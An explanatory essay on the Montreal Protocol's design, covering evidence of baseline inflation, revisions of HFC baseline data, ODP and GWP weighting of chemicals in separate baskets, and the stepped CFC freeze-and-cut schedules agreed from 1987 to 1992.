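The only statistical test of baseline inflation concerns the original CFC limits. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) noted that world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by an average of 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.2% a year from 1983 to 1987. Output began to grow as governments started negotiating over the ozone layer. Three years of growth at that rate raise output by about a fifth, so halving production from 1986 levels meant cutting it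 by only about 40% from 1983 levels.

The three economists treated the United States and the rest of the world, mainly Western Europe and Japan, as two players who each choose their output based on the other's. They used yearly data from 1958, with national income representing demand and the oil price representing costs. They asked whether each side responded differently to the other's output after 1983. They called a player aggressive if it answered a rival's increase with a large increase of its own. They found that the two sides' behaviour had changed in different ways, and that the net effect raised world production.

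This is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. The critical period contains only five yearly observations, and one, 1987, came too late to affect a 1986 baseline. The world economy was also recovering from a recession in 1983, and national income may not fully reflect how the recovery affected demand for refrigerators, cars and foam. Formal talks on limits did not open until December 1986, when the eventual baseline year was almost over. A company that raised output in 1984 to secure a higher baseline would have had to guess that a treaty was coming, that it would use past production, and roughly which year it would pick. The company would also have shared the benefit with its domestic competitors, since baselines belong to countries. Some firms may have reasoned this way, but ordinary growth explains most of the rise at least as well.

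Article 5 parties had much more notice. Under the 1995 adjustments, their HCFC baseline was to be their consumption in 2015, with a freeze from 2016. A country could have increased its HCFC use for twenty years, and the freeze would have let it continue at the level it had reached. In 2007 the parties replaced that baseline with average consumption in 2009 and 2010 and moved the freeze to 2013. This left little more than a year between the decision and the start of the averaging period.

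By 2025 the limit had dropped to 32.5% of the baseline. The 104 Article 5 parties that had reported by August 2026 consumed 2,090 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs, 23% of their combined baselines. Some of the gap between consumption and the limit may come from high baselines, and some could come from conversions that the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's fund for Article 5 parties, paid for ahead of schedule. These totals don't show how much each contributed.

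World HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but production and consumption in Article 5 parties began to fall in 2023. That was the year between the end of Group 1's averaging period and the start of its limits. A country that had been importing extra HFCs to raise its baseline would have stopped that year, and could have used its stocks instead. But importers also knew that limits were a year away, and manufacturers were switching to refrigerants with less effect on the climate. Because parties count HFCs in carbon dioxide equivalents, that switch can lower consumption even as the number of air conditioners grows. The Secretariat reports the fall without connecting it to the baseline.

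Growth can also leave a country with a baseline that is too low. The middle of Group 1's averaging period is 2021, three years before the freeze. A country whose HFC use grows by 10% a year needs 33% more in 2024 than in 2021, and one growing by 15% needs 52% more. The added share of the HCFC baseline has to cover that difference. That share may be generous for a country that had already replaced most of its HCFCs with HFCs. In the 2025 reports, the same 104 parties' HFC consumption was 22% below their combined baselines. Their total reported HFC production was slightly below zero, which shows that China is not among them, so the 22% figure is weak evidence about the Article 5 parties as a whole.

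The COVID-19 pandemic also depressed imports during Group 1's averaging period. In 2023 the parties took a decision on the pandemic's effect on some countries' HFC baselines (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). Saint Lucia consumed 25% more than its baseline in 2024. In its account of the 2023 decisions, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes that the country will not have to answer for this excess until its 2026 data are available (EIA, 2025).

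EIA counted 14 countries, out of 122 with usable data, that reported HFC consumption above their baselines in 2023 or 2024. Those 14, at least, did not have baselines high enough to cover their later consumption. But many of the countries over their limits are small, and a single shipment can decide whether they comply. Samoa exceeded its limit by 39% in 2025, an excess of 8,103 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or less than six tonnes of the common refrigerant HFC-134a. Such cases are little evidence of whether a large economy raised its baseline on purpose. Testing that would require each large importer's stocks and monthly customs records for the averaging years, and the parties' annual reports contain neither.

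### Correcting the figures

A government can change the import figures it reported for a past year, so the parties require approval for any change to baseline data. Under Decision XIII/15, from 2001, a party takes its request to the Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance. That committee works with the Secretariat and the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to confirm that the change is justified, then puts it to the annual meeting of all parties. The Fund has its own reason to check, because it pays for cuts in consumption. Decision XV/19, from 2003, sets out the information and documents a party must supply, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting provisions and clarifications associated with reporting of information* explains.

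In 2005 Iran used the procedure to request new carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform figures for all three of its averaging years. Requests have become more common since Group 1's HFC baselines took effect. In July 2025 the committee forwarded HFC revisions for seven parties to that year's annual meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-seventh meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025). By November the list had grown to eleven parties, including Brazil, Nigeria, Tuvalu and Niue, according to the Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). One of the requests, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, concerned HCFCs, and the parties accepted its evidence. Guinea was also on the list, and in August 2026 the Secretariat still showed its 2024 consumption as 2% above its baseline.

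The committee considered four more HFC requests in 2026. It recommended approval for Belize and kept those from Armenia, Mali and Somalia under consideration. South Africa asked for more time to check its data, so the committee put off that request until its meeting at the end of October.

Belize had one of its reported consumption figures corrected downward, although the higher figure would have raised its limit. It had reported HFC consumption of 73,601 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2020, 1,137,903 for 2021 and 121,648 for 2022, and it asked to change the 2021 figure to 112,035. The original looks like a slip of a digit or so. It had more than quadrupled the three-year average, to about 444,000 tonnes, which gave Belize extra room worth more than three years of its actual consumption in every year of the freeze. Most countries could have gained far less by importing more, and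 Belize would have gained this room without spending anything.

The other three requests would raise the figures. Armenia's average for the three years would go up by 82%, and Somalia's figure for 2022 would nearly triple. Mali's change is much larger:

| Mali's HFC consumption (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 81,130 | 50,780 | 106,988 | 79,633 |
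| As proposed | 1,414,693 | 1,079,923 | 1,026,175 | 1,173,597 |

Mali's baseline is now 399,935 tonnes, of which about 320,300 comes from its HCFC baseline. If the parties accept the new data, the baseline will rise to about 1,493,900. Mali has an obvious interest in the change, since its reported consumption for 2025 was 1,571,571 tonnes, nearly four times its current limit. The request is still plausible, because the old figures would mean that Mali's HFC use grew about twentyfold in four years, which is harder to believe than poor record-keeping. Even with the new baseline, Mali would be out of compliance, because its 2025 consumption would be 5% over the limit.

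A party above its limit can also correct its consumption figure, which does not require a vote of all the parties. Four countries that first reported HFC consumption above their 2024 limits did this, and all four ended up below them. Mozambique's figure fell from 1,184,182 tonnes to 652,110, against a limit of 655,255, and Uganda's fell by more than half. These may all be honest corrections. A government that is over its limit has reason to recheck its records, and a correction that left it over the limit would not have closed its case. Eritrea's correction of 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent took it from 17 tonnes over its limit to 4 tonnes under. The correction equals about 15 kilograms of HFC-134a, roughly what one refrigerant cylinder holds.

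## How are different chemicals added together, and why in several baskets?

A baseline is a single number even when it covers several chemicals. The US baseline of 305,964 ODP-tonnes covers five CFCs that do different amounts of damage per tonne. Weighting each chemical's tonnage by its ODP lets the five be added together. The ODPs also set the rate at which a country may exchange one chemical for another within a group.

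### How scientists estimate an ODP

A chemical's ODP is the long-run loss of total global ozone from emitting a fixed tonnage of it every year, divided by the long-run loss from emitting the same tonnage of CFC-11 every year. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of exactly 1. "Long-run" means that emissions have continued until the chemical's concentration has stopped rising.

According to UNEP's record of the April 1987 session, the scientists advising the negotiators said that how much ozone a chemical destroys depends on how fast it escapes into the air, how long it survives there, and how efficiently it destroys ozone in the stratosphere. The ODP combines survival and efficiency but leaves out the rate of escape, so a tonne of halon in a sealed cylinder counts the same as a tonne that a fire crew has just released.

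Scientists can calculate an ODP with large computer models of the atmosphere, or estimate it from measurements with a simpler formula:

ODP = (lifetime ÷ lifetime of CFC-11) × (fraction released ÷ fraction released from CFC-11) × (molecular mass of CFC-11 ÷ molecular mass of the chemical) × (chlorine atoms + 60 × bromine atoms) ÷ 3

A longer lifetime lets more of the chemical build up. The "fraction released" is the share of the chemical that has broken down and freed its chlorine or bromine by the time the air has spent about three years in the stratosphere. The ratio of masses converts tonnes into numbers of molecules. The last term adds up the harmful atoms in each molecule, counting one bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms, and divides by the three chlorine atoms in CFC-11.

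CFC-115, once common in supermarket freezers, shows how these factors can pull in opposite directions. Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues (2026), in *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes*, used measurements from the stratosphere to estimate its lifetime at 404 years and its fraction released at 0.06. With 52 years and about 0.47 for CFC-11, the formula gives

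(404 ÷ 52) × (0.06 ÷ 0.47) × (137.4 ÷ 154.5) × (1 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.29,

close to the 0.28 that the team reports. CFC-115 lasts nearly eight times as long as CFC-11 but has an ODP of less than a third, because it has only one chlorine atom and releases it very slowly. HCFC-22 has a low ODP for a different reason. Its molecule contains a hydrogen atom, which lets reactions in the lower atmosphere destroy most of it before it can reach the stratosphere.

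Scientists use a ratio because the absolute ozone loss is much harder to predict. In April 1987 the forecasts depended heavily on assumptions about other gases, and slower growth in methane or carbon dioxide would have meant more ozone loss from the same CFCs. Errors in these assumptions affect CFC-11 and the chemical being compared in much the same way, so they largely cancel out in the ratio. Another well-studied chemical could have served as the reference, because changing it would multiply every ODP by the same number and leave limits set as percentages of a baseline exactly as strict.

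An ODP describes a long-run balance, so it doesn't show when the damage happens. Methyl chloroform, a solvent, survives in the atmosphere for about five years, and CFC-12 for about 102. Ten tonnes of methyl chloroform and one tonne of CFC-12 each count as one ODP-tonne, but the solvent does nearly all its damage within a couple of decades, while the CFC does its damage over centuries. NOAA therefore plots stratospheric chlorine and bromine alongside ODP-weighted emissions when it compares policies.

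### The weighted sum

Written as a formula, the calculated level that the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* defines for each group is

level = (mass₁ × ODP₁) + (mass₂ × ODP₂) + …

with one term for each chemical in the group.

The scientists' April 1987 table listed the main chemicals' ODPs and approximate world production in 1985. Multiplying the two columns gives the following.

| Chemical | Production in 1985 (thousand tonnes) | ODP in the April table | Weighted production (thousand ODP-tonnes) | Share |
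|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 340 | 1.0 | 340 | 30.8% |
| CFC-12 | 440 | 1.0 | 440 | 39.9% |
| CFC-113 | 160 | 0.8 | 128 | 11.6% |
| Halon-1301 | about 10 | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Halon-1211 | about 10 | 3 | 30 | 2.7% |
| HCFC-22 | 210 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Methyl chloroform | 550 | 0.1 | 55 | 5.0% |
| Total | 1,720 | | 1,103.5 | |

CFC-11 and CFC-12 together made up 70.7% of the weighted total, and CFC-113 made up 11.6%. These shares match the scientists' statement that the first two caused about 70% of the predicted depletion and CFC-113 about 12%. Weighting changes the shares of the other chemicals most. Methyl chloroform was 32% of the tonnage but only 5% of the weighted total, while the two halons were about 1% of the tonnage and nearly 12% of the weighted total.

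The shares describe what would eventually happen if production continued at 1985 rates and all of it escaped. The scientists pointed out that factories used some of the HCFC-22 and CFC-113 as feedstock, and that not all of each year's production escaped that year. The table also left out carbon tetrachloride, which was mainly a raw material for making CFC-11 and CFC-12.

### Two ways to make the same cut

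Suppose a country consumes 6,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) in its baseline year. Its baseline is (6,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 10,000 ODP-tonnes, and a 20% cut limits it to 8,000. It can meet that limit in many ways, including these three.

| | CFC-12 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Total (ODP-tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
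| Cut each chemical by 20% | 4,800 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Cut mainly CFC-12 | 4,200 | 4,750 | 8,000 |
| Cut mainly CFC-113 | 5,800 | 2,750 | 8,000 |

Suppose most of the country's CFC-12 goes into spray cans, where replacing a tonne costs $1,000, and its CFC-113 cleans electronic parts, where replacing a tonne costs $4,000. Cutting both by the same percentage would cost $5.2 million. Cutting mainly CFC-12 would cost $2.8 million, and cutting mainly CFC-113 would cost $9.2 million. A country with cheap alternatives for cleaning and none for refrigeration would instead cut mainly CFC-113. The government doesn't need to know these costs in advance, since it can set one weighted quota and let importers and manufacturers decide which chemical to give up.

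This freedom was most valuable to countries that relied heavily on one of the less common CFCs. On the 1985 figures, the world could have cut its weighted CFC production by 20% without giving up any CFC-113, by cutting CFC-11 and CFC-12 by about 23%. Ending all CFC-113 production would have achieved only a 14% cut. Japan's electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and in April 1987 Japan's delegate asked for limits that took account of whether substitutes existed. With a basket, Japan could protect that use by making deeper cuts in refrigerants, foams and sprays. The EC could make cuts in its spray cans. The United States had already stopped using CFCs in most of its spray cans, so it had fewer cheap cuts left to make in exchange for keeping other uses.

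### How the parties drew the groups

In April 1987 the United States wanted one weighted total for all "fully halogenated" chemicals, meaning those in which chlorine, fluorine or bromine atoms have replaced all the hydrogen. That covered CFCs and halons. The scientific advisers also recommended treating the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a group. They warned that the treaty would not protect the ozone layer if it let manufacturers replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with CFC-114 or CFC-115.

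Other governments were not ready for such a long list. The EC's delegate said its proposals applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12. Delegates broadly agreed to include CFC-113, but some wanted more information on CFC-114 and CFC-115. CFC-115 was difficult because manufacturers mixed it with HCFC-22 to make a refrigerant with an ODP of only 0.3. One delegate objected that UNEP's Governing Council had authorised talks on CFCs alone, so the group couldn't discuss halons. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, agreed to ask the Council for a wider mandate. The delegates did decide to add chemicals together in any limit they adopted, which Tolba called a major advance.

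The treaty that governments signed in September covered all five CFCs and three halons, in two groups. It required them to halve CFCs but only freeze halons, and a single limit on the combined total could not have set both schedules. Separate groups let governments limit halons at once without first agreeing to cut them as fast as CFCs.

The halon weights were also uncertain. The scientists called their ODPs provisional and warned that the values depended on how much chlorine was already in the stratosphere, since bromine and chlorine destroy ozone partly by reacting together. They had assumed about 2.5 parts per billion of chlorine, the estimated level in 1987. More chlorine would make each tonne of halon more destructive. If halons and CFCs had shared a basket, a halon weight that was too low would have let a country replace CFCs with halons and do more damage without raising its total.

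Under a freeze on one combined total, the EC could have given up its CFC aerosols and made room for about 13,600 extra tonnes of halon-1301, more than the world made in 1985. Fire-protection firms probably wouldn't have wanted that much halon, but even a much smaller exchange would have replaced gas that escapes within months with gas that leaks out over decades. NOAA (2014) projected that the halon bank would contribute more to ozone depletion over the following 35 years than any other bank of ozone-depleting chemicals. Production under separate limits built up that bank, and a shared limit could have made it larger.

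The parties kept adding separate groups of chemicals. According to UNEP's *Final Report*, one speaker in the working group before the parties' 1990 London meeting proposed different terms for each family. Production of the original CFCs would end by 2000, halons would fall by half by 1995, and any other CFC with an ODP above 0.1 would get its own timetable. The scenarios in UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) also varied the chemicals separately. In one, countries phased out CFCs but left methyl chloroform uncontrolled, in another they froze it, and in a third they also phased out carbon tetrachloride. The parties put carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform in separate groups, each containing only that chemical. In its current form, the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) sets limits for six groups of chemicals in separate articles, from Article 2A for CFCs to Article 2F for HCFCs.

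In a group with only one chemical, a party cannot exchange one chemical for another, and the chemical's ODP does not affect how strict the percentage limits are. If a party's baseline is 1,000 tonnes of methyl chloroform, a 50% limit allows it 500 tonnes whether the ODP is 0.1 or 0.2, because the same weight multiplies both the baseline and the limit. The ODP still matters in these groups for reporting, for comparing damage, and for rules that use a fixed weighted quantity, such as the Annex B ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person.

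HCFCs also got a separate limit, although their weights are so low that sharing one with CFCs would have had a modest effect at first. In the 1989 scenarios, HCFCs with an average ODP of 0.05 replaced half of the CFCs, so they would have added only about 2.5% of the ODP-tonnes that they and other measures replaced. But as long as the combined limit stayed above zero, a shared basket would have let a country keep one tonne of CFC-12 for every 18 tonnes of HCFC-22 it gave up.

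### What one basket would have put at risk

In a single basket, many different mixes of chemicals can meet the same weighted limit, and their effects on ozone at any given date can differ. Daniel, Solomon and colleagues (2012), in *Limitations of single-basket trading*, compared the Protocol's separate baskets with a single basket in which countries could have traded reductions across all the chemicals. They concluded that, because of these differences, a single basket could have put the treaty's short-term success at risk.

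Suppose, for simplicity, that methyl chloroform and CFC-12 have each reached a steady concentration and each causes 50 units of ozone loss. A single basket then requires a 50% cut. Countries' separate choices could lead the world to stop emitting methyl chloroform and leave CFC-12 alone, or the reverse. If we ignore the few years that gases take to reach the stratosphere, the remaining ozone loss is as follows.

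| Years after the cut | Methyl chloroform ends | CFC-12 ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 57 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 81 |
| 100 | 50 | 69 |

Both choices eventually halve the loss, but after ten years one has reduced it by 43% and the other by only 5%. A government could not tell from the weighted totals which result it was getting. Separate limits on the two chemicals would fix the result in advance, apart from uncertainty in the science.

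Daniel and colleagues then applied the idea to climate policy, where the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had put several greenhouse gases in one basket. They found that the ambiguity was smaller when countries phased out emissions quickly. For example, if two chemicals each start at 50 units, a 50% cut in the total leaves 50 units, which could consist entirely of either one. A 90% cut leaves only 10 units, so the most extreme mixes differ much less.

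The climate calculations left out technology and cost, so they show the full range of outcomes that a rule would permit. Countries would probably have used only part of that range. For example, nobody would have given up refrigeration to keep methyl chloroform, even if the rule allowed it. The finding still matters because the treaty's parties had to judge every few years whether their limits were working. Mack McFarland of DuPont co-wrote the paper, so support for separate baskets extended beyond government scientists.

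Some later work on climate policy also favours separate accounts. Pfadt-Trilling and Fortier (2024), in *We must re-evaluate assumptions about carbon trading for effective climate change mitigation*, recommend a separate target for each greenhouse gas. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* favours two baskets on scientific grounds, one for gases that accumulate and one for short-lived gases, because reported emissions would then correspond more directly to warming, but it acknowledges that this could be costly.

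### The case for wider trading

The economic argument for one basket extends the spray-can example to every chemical. If eliminating one more ODP-tonne costs $1,000 in the CFC group and $6,000 in the halon group, moving one ODP-tonne of the required cut from halons to CFCs saves $5,000 and leaves the weighted total unchanged. *Do methane emissions converge?*, a cross-country study, gives as the main economic reason for combining greenhouse gases that the cuts happen where they cost least. Separate baskets give up these savings because cuts can't be moved between groups.

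Separate baskets can also remove a reason to cut below the limit. Under a halon freeze, a country that had already stabilised its supply gained no extra CFC allowance by saving more halon. In a shared basket, each tonne of halon-1301 it saved would have allowed ten more tonnes of CFC-12. A government might then have paid fire services to stop releasing halon in tests, or to collect it from old systems.

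MacGregor's *HCFCs for Halons* proposed an exchange of this kind on behalf of a fire-protection company with a commercial interest in the outcome. Manufacturers could make HCFCs for fire protection if they destroyed halons equal to 5% of the HCFCs' weight. For 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, the exchange would add 5.5 ODP-tonnes and destroy 5 tonnes of halon, equivalent to 50 ODP-tonnes if it was halon-1301 or 15 if it was halon-1211. This gain depends on whether the halon would otherwise have escaped, and a company would naturally start with the stocks that were easiest to collect, including some already safely stored. The Protocol credits approved destruction against production, but only within the same group.

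Separate treatment could also make countries more willing to join an agreement, according to the same methane study, because they would face less uncertainty over the exchange rate between gases. The economist Scott Barrett argues that Kyoto bundled every gas and sector into one agreement to keep costs low, which made enforcement only as strong as its weakest part. He recommends separate but linked agreements, each enforced in a way that suits its gas. The ozone treaty's groups are a milder form of separation, because they sit within one agreement and share its trade measures.

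For ozone, the savings from a single basket would have shrunk as the limits tightened, because once every group has to reach zero, trading between groups can only change the order in which countries give up the chemicals. The ambiguity that Daniel and colleagues describe shrinks too. Both the savings and the ambiguity mattered more in 1987, when governments had agreed only to halve CFCs and freeze halons. No one knew then how quickly substitutes would become available, and the weights for halons were among the least certain. Separate groups were safer, although they probably made some early cuts more expensive than necessary.

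### Weights as legal numbers

The ODPs in the treaty's annexes are legal values, so a party must use them even if scientists have since found better ones. The annexes describe the values as estimates that the parties will review, but also contain rules for handling uncertainty.

For many HCFCs the annex gives a range, because isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms arranged differently, can have different ODPs. According to the Centre for International Law's text of the annexes, parties must use the highest value in the range. HCFC-235 has a range of 0.03 to 0.52, so a tonne of its least damaging isomer counts for about 17 times its estimated damage. The commercially important isomers have their own values. HCFC-123 counts as 0.02, although the range for its family runs up to 0.06. HCFC-141b counts as 0.11, which is above its family's range of 0.005 to 0.07. The ranges are rough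 estimates, whereas the single values are calculated from laboratory measurements.

The parties can revise an ODP through an adjustment. They first listed methyl bromide at 0.7 and later lowered it to 0.6. Because methyl bromide is alone in its group, the change reduced every party's reported ODP-tonnes of it by a seventh but did not alter how many actual tonnes any percentage limit allowed.

Revising a weight in a larger group is harder, because it changes who complies. Return to the country with 6,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 of CFC-113, and suppose the parties lower CFC-113's ODP from 0.8 to 0.6. Its baseline becomes 9,000 ODP-tonnes and its limit after a 20% cut becomes 7,200. If it had cut mainly CFC-113, its consumption is now

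5,800 + (2,750 × 0.6) = 7,450 ODP-tonnes,

and it is 250 over the limit without having bought a single extra tonne. If it had cut mainly CFC-12, its consumption is 7,050 and it has room to spare. Companies that had invested in replacing CFC-113 would find that part of their effort no longer counted. Fixed weights protect them from this, at the price of keeping known errors.

Some of those errors are now large. In 1987 the scientists described their values for CFC-114 (1.0), CFC-115 (0.6), halon-1211 (3) and halon-1301 (10) as provisional and asked for better calculations. The treaty still uses all four values. Tuffnell and colleagues put CFC-114 at 0.52 and CFC-115 at 0.28, about half the legal values. They estimate 0.44 for CFC-13, one of the CFCs added in 1990, compared with 1.0 in the treaty.

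| Chemical | ODP in the treaty | Tuffnell and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-13 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 0.28 |

If a chemical's weight is too high, replacing it with another chemical in the same basket can increase ozone damage. A country that gave up one tonne of CFC-115 could use 0.6 tonnes more CFC-12, although on the new estimate giving up the CFC-115 prevented only 0.28 ODP-tonnes of damage. The total effect was small, because the world made very little CFC-114 or CFC-115 in 1985. Correcting the weights now would not change what anyone may produce under the CFC limit, because that limit is zero.

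The scientific values still matter for interpreting atmospheric measurements. Tuffnell and colleagues found that CFC-13 and CFC-115 break down about 260 years sooner than earlier estimates suggested. If so, emissions must have been higher than scientists thought to produce the measured concentrations. The Protocol's scientific assessments include their own lists of ODPs, such as the one by Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022) in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A new estimate in an assessment does not change the treaty's weights unless the parties adopt it.

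### Carbon dioxide equivalents for HFCs

The 1987 table listed HFC-134a, under the name CFC-134a, as a possible substitute with an ODP of zero. The scientists noted that CFCs and their substitutes could also warm the climate, and asked UNEP to measure this effect to help judge which substitutes were acceptable. In 2016 the parties gave HFC-134a a weight of 1,430 for its warming effect.

That weight is its global warming potential (GWP), which is the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over 100 years divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. HFC weights range from 53 for HFC-152 to 14,800 for HFC-23, a far wider range than that of the original CFCs, so the choice of chemical can affect the total more than the tonnage does.

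Many air conditioners use R-410A, a mixture of equal parts HFC-32 (GWP 675) and HFC-125 (GWP 3,500). A country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of it has a level of

(500 × 675) + (500 × 3,500) = 2,087,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

If it switches entirely to HFC-32, the same limit allows it about 3,090 tonnes. It could then supply three times as much refrigerant without exceeding its old level, or supply the same amount and cut its level by 68%.

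The annexes also give GWPs for the main CFCs and HCFCs, because countries need them to calculate the HCFC share of their HFC baselines. An HCFC with no listed GWP counts as zero until the parties add a value, so having used it adds nothing to a country's HFC baseline. The rule for uncertain ODPs is the opposite, since parties use the top of the range. In practice, though, the few HCFCs that countries used in quantity all have a listed GWP.

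Putting almost all HFCs under one limit creates a weaker form of the timing problem. HFC-32 lasts about five years in the atmosphere and HFC-143a about fifty, so two countries with equal totals can cause different amounts of warming over the next two decades. But their lifetimes differ much less than those of methyl chloroform and CFC-12. One basket also suits the policy better here, because the parties want manufacturers to switch from HFCs with high GWPs to HFCs with low ones.

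The European Union had proposed a wider basket for Article 5 parties, with a combined limit on HCFCs and HFCs in carbon dioxide equivalents. Under such a limit, a country that gave up 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 (GWP 1,810) could have used the resulting 1.81 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for about 870 tonnes of R-410A or 2,680 tonnes of HFC-32. The country could have moved from HCFCs to HFCs at its own pace, and negotiators would not have had to guess how much HFC each country would need to replace its HCFCs. But the ozone schedule already required these countries to give up HCFCs, and the combined limit would have let them cancel the whole climate benefit of doing so by using more HFCs.

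The EU originally distinguished between listed substances, but by the time UNEP consolidated the four competing proposals in 2016, the EU had said it would not pursue that distinction. The Kigali Amendment gave HFCs their own limit. HCFCs affect that limit only through the baseline, so what a party later does with its remaining HCFCs does not change it.

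## Why did the limits begin with a freeze and then fall in steps?

The 1987 treaty limited industrial countries to their 1986 level of CFCs for four years, followed by two cuts, the last in July 1998. The parties changed this schedule in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992, both times before the first cut took effect.

The table compares the three versions with the schedule for Article 5 parties. The percentages in that schedule apply to the parties' average for 1995 to 1997. The dates come from the original text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), from UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) and from UNEP's *Annex A*, a summary of the current limits. A year without a month means 1 January.

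| CFC limit, as a share of the baseline | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80% | July 1993 | | | |
| 50% | July 1998 | 1995 | | 2005 |
| 25% | | | 1994 | |
| 15% | | 1997 | | 2007 |
| Zero | | 2000 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Total allowed in the first ten and a half years, in years of baseline supply | 8.75 | 6.95 | 5.00 | 6.95 |

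The last row adds up the yearly limits. Under the Copenhagen schedule, for example, an industrial country could consume its full 1986 level for four and a half years and a quarter of that level for two more, a total equal to five years of consumption at the 1986 level. At the London meeting, one observer group argued that this total was the crucial issue and estimated that Tolba's proposals would allow 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs before the phase-out and the EC's about 2 million.

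The London revision brought the 50% limit forward by three and a half years and added a phase-out, but it also dropped the 80% step. The freeze would therefore have lasted until the end of 1994, eighteen months longer than under the 1987 text. This would have allowed extra supply equal to 0.3 of a year's baseline amount, which the lower limit in 1995 would have offset exactly. The Copenhagen revision then cut the 1994 limit to 25%, so the looser limit applied only in the second half of 1993.

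The adjustment in UNEP's *Annex I* (1995) tied Article 5 parties to the London dates with a ten-year delay, so they had to stop in 2010. Under the Copenhagen dates with the same delay, they would have had to stop in 2006.

### The 150% limit

Anyone who reads the current treaty text in order finds a CFC limit of 100%, then one of 150%, then one of 25%. The middle figure looks like permission to grow by half, but it belongs to the eighteen-month control period from July 1991 to December 1992, so the permitted annual rate was

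150% ÷ 1.5 years = 100% of the 1986 level per year.

A country with a baseline of 10,000 ODP-tonnes could consume 15,000 in those eighteen months, or about 833 a month, the same average rate it was allowed before and after.

The long period corrected a mismatch between the control periods and the calendar years for which parties reported their data. The freeze had begun on 1 July 1989, the first day of the seventh month after the treaty entered into force. The lawyers who prepared the July 1987 draft had already warned, in a footnote that UNEP circulated with the text, that calendar-year data might leave it unclear which year's figures showed compliance. The parties could instead have added a six-month period with a limit of 50%, but readers might have mistaken that for a cut.

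### The timetables on offer in April 1987

By the April 1987 session in Geneva, nearly every delegation accepted a freeze at 1986 levels, but they disagreed about what should follow. UNEP records the proposals of Tolba, Switzerland and the EC, and a National Security Council strategy paper gives the dates for the American proposal.

| Proposal | Freeze | First cut | Later cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
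| Tolba | 1990 | 20% by 1992 | A further 20% of the 1986 level every two years, to zero by 2000 |
| United States | Within two years of entry into force | 20% after two to four years | Up to 50% after eight to ten years and up to 95% after fourteen to sixteen |
| Switzerland | At once | 50% within five years | Periodic reviews |
| EC | Within two years of entry into force | 20% | Decided at reviews every four years |

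Of these timetables, only Tolba's set a date for reaching zero, and it included scientific reviews in 1992 and 1996 to check whether the cuts should continue. The American timetable ended almost as low, with a 95% cut, but took much longer. Counting from the protocol's entry into force in 1989, that cut would have come between 2003 and 2005, and both later stages depended on the science.

The EC first offered a 20% cut within six years, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987). It later shortened the deadline to four years. Its delegate in Geneva called 20% the strictest cut that the largest possible number of countries could accept, and argued that a deeper cut would be pointless if important producers then refused to sign. Japan also wanted a treaty that many countries could support. The Soviet delegate was content to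 start at modest levels.

Winfried Lang, the Austrian who chaired the talks, gave a more general reason for steps. He told the delegates that they could not settle in detail what should happen ten or more years later, and that governments should review or reconfirm later action as the evidence came in. The compromise followed that advice. Governments committed firmly to the EC's 20% cut and attached a condition to the deeper cut that the United States and others wanted.

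### A cut that applied unless the parties stopped it

The cut to 50% was to apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise". To stop it, opponents needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of all the parties' consumption. Cuts not yet in the schedule needed the parties' approval. If consensus failed, supporters needed two-thirds of the votes and had to account for at least half of the consumption.

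In April, delegates had compared two rules for a further 30% cut, both of which appeared in UNEP's draft. Under the first, the cut would take effect six years after the protocol entered into force if a majority of the parties approved it. Under the second, it would take effect after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it. If 60 parties voted, the number that had joined by June 1990, and 35 opposed the cut, it would fail under the first rule because only 25 supported it. It would go ahead under the second because blocking it would take 40 votes. The second rule would also keep the cut in place if the meeting were deadlocked or the scientific evidence were too unclear to change anyone's position.

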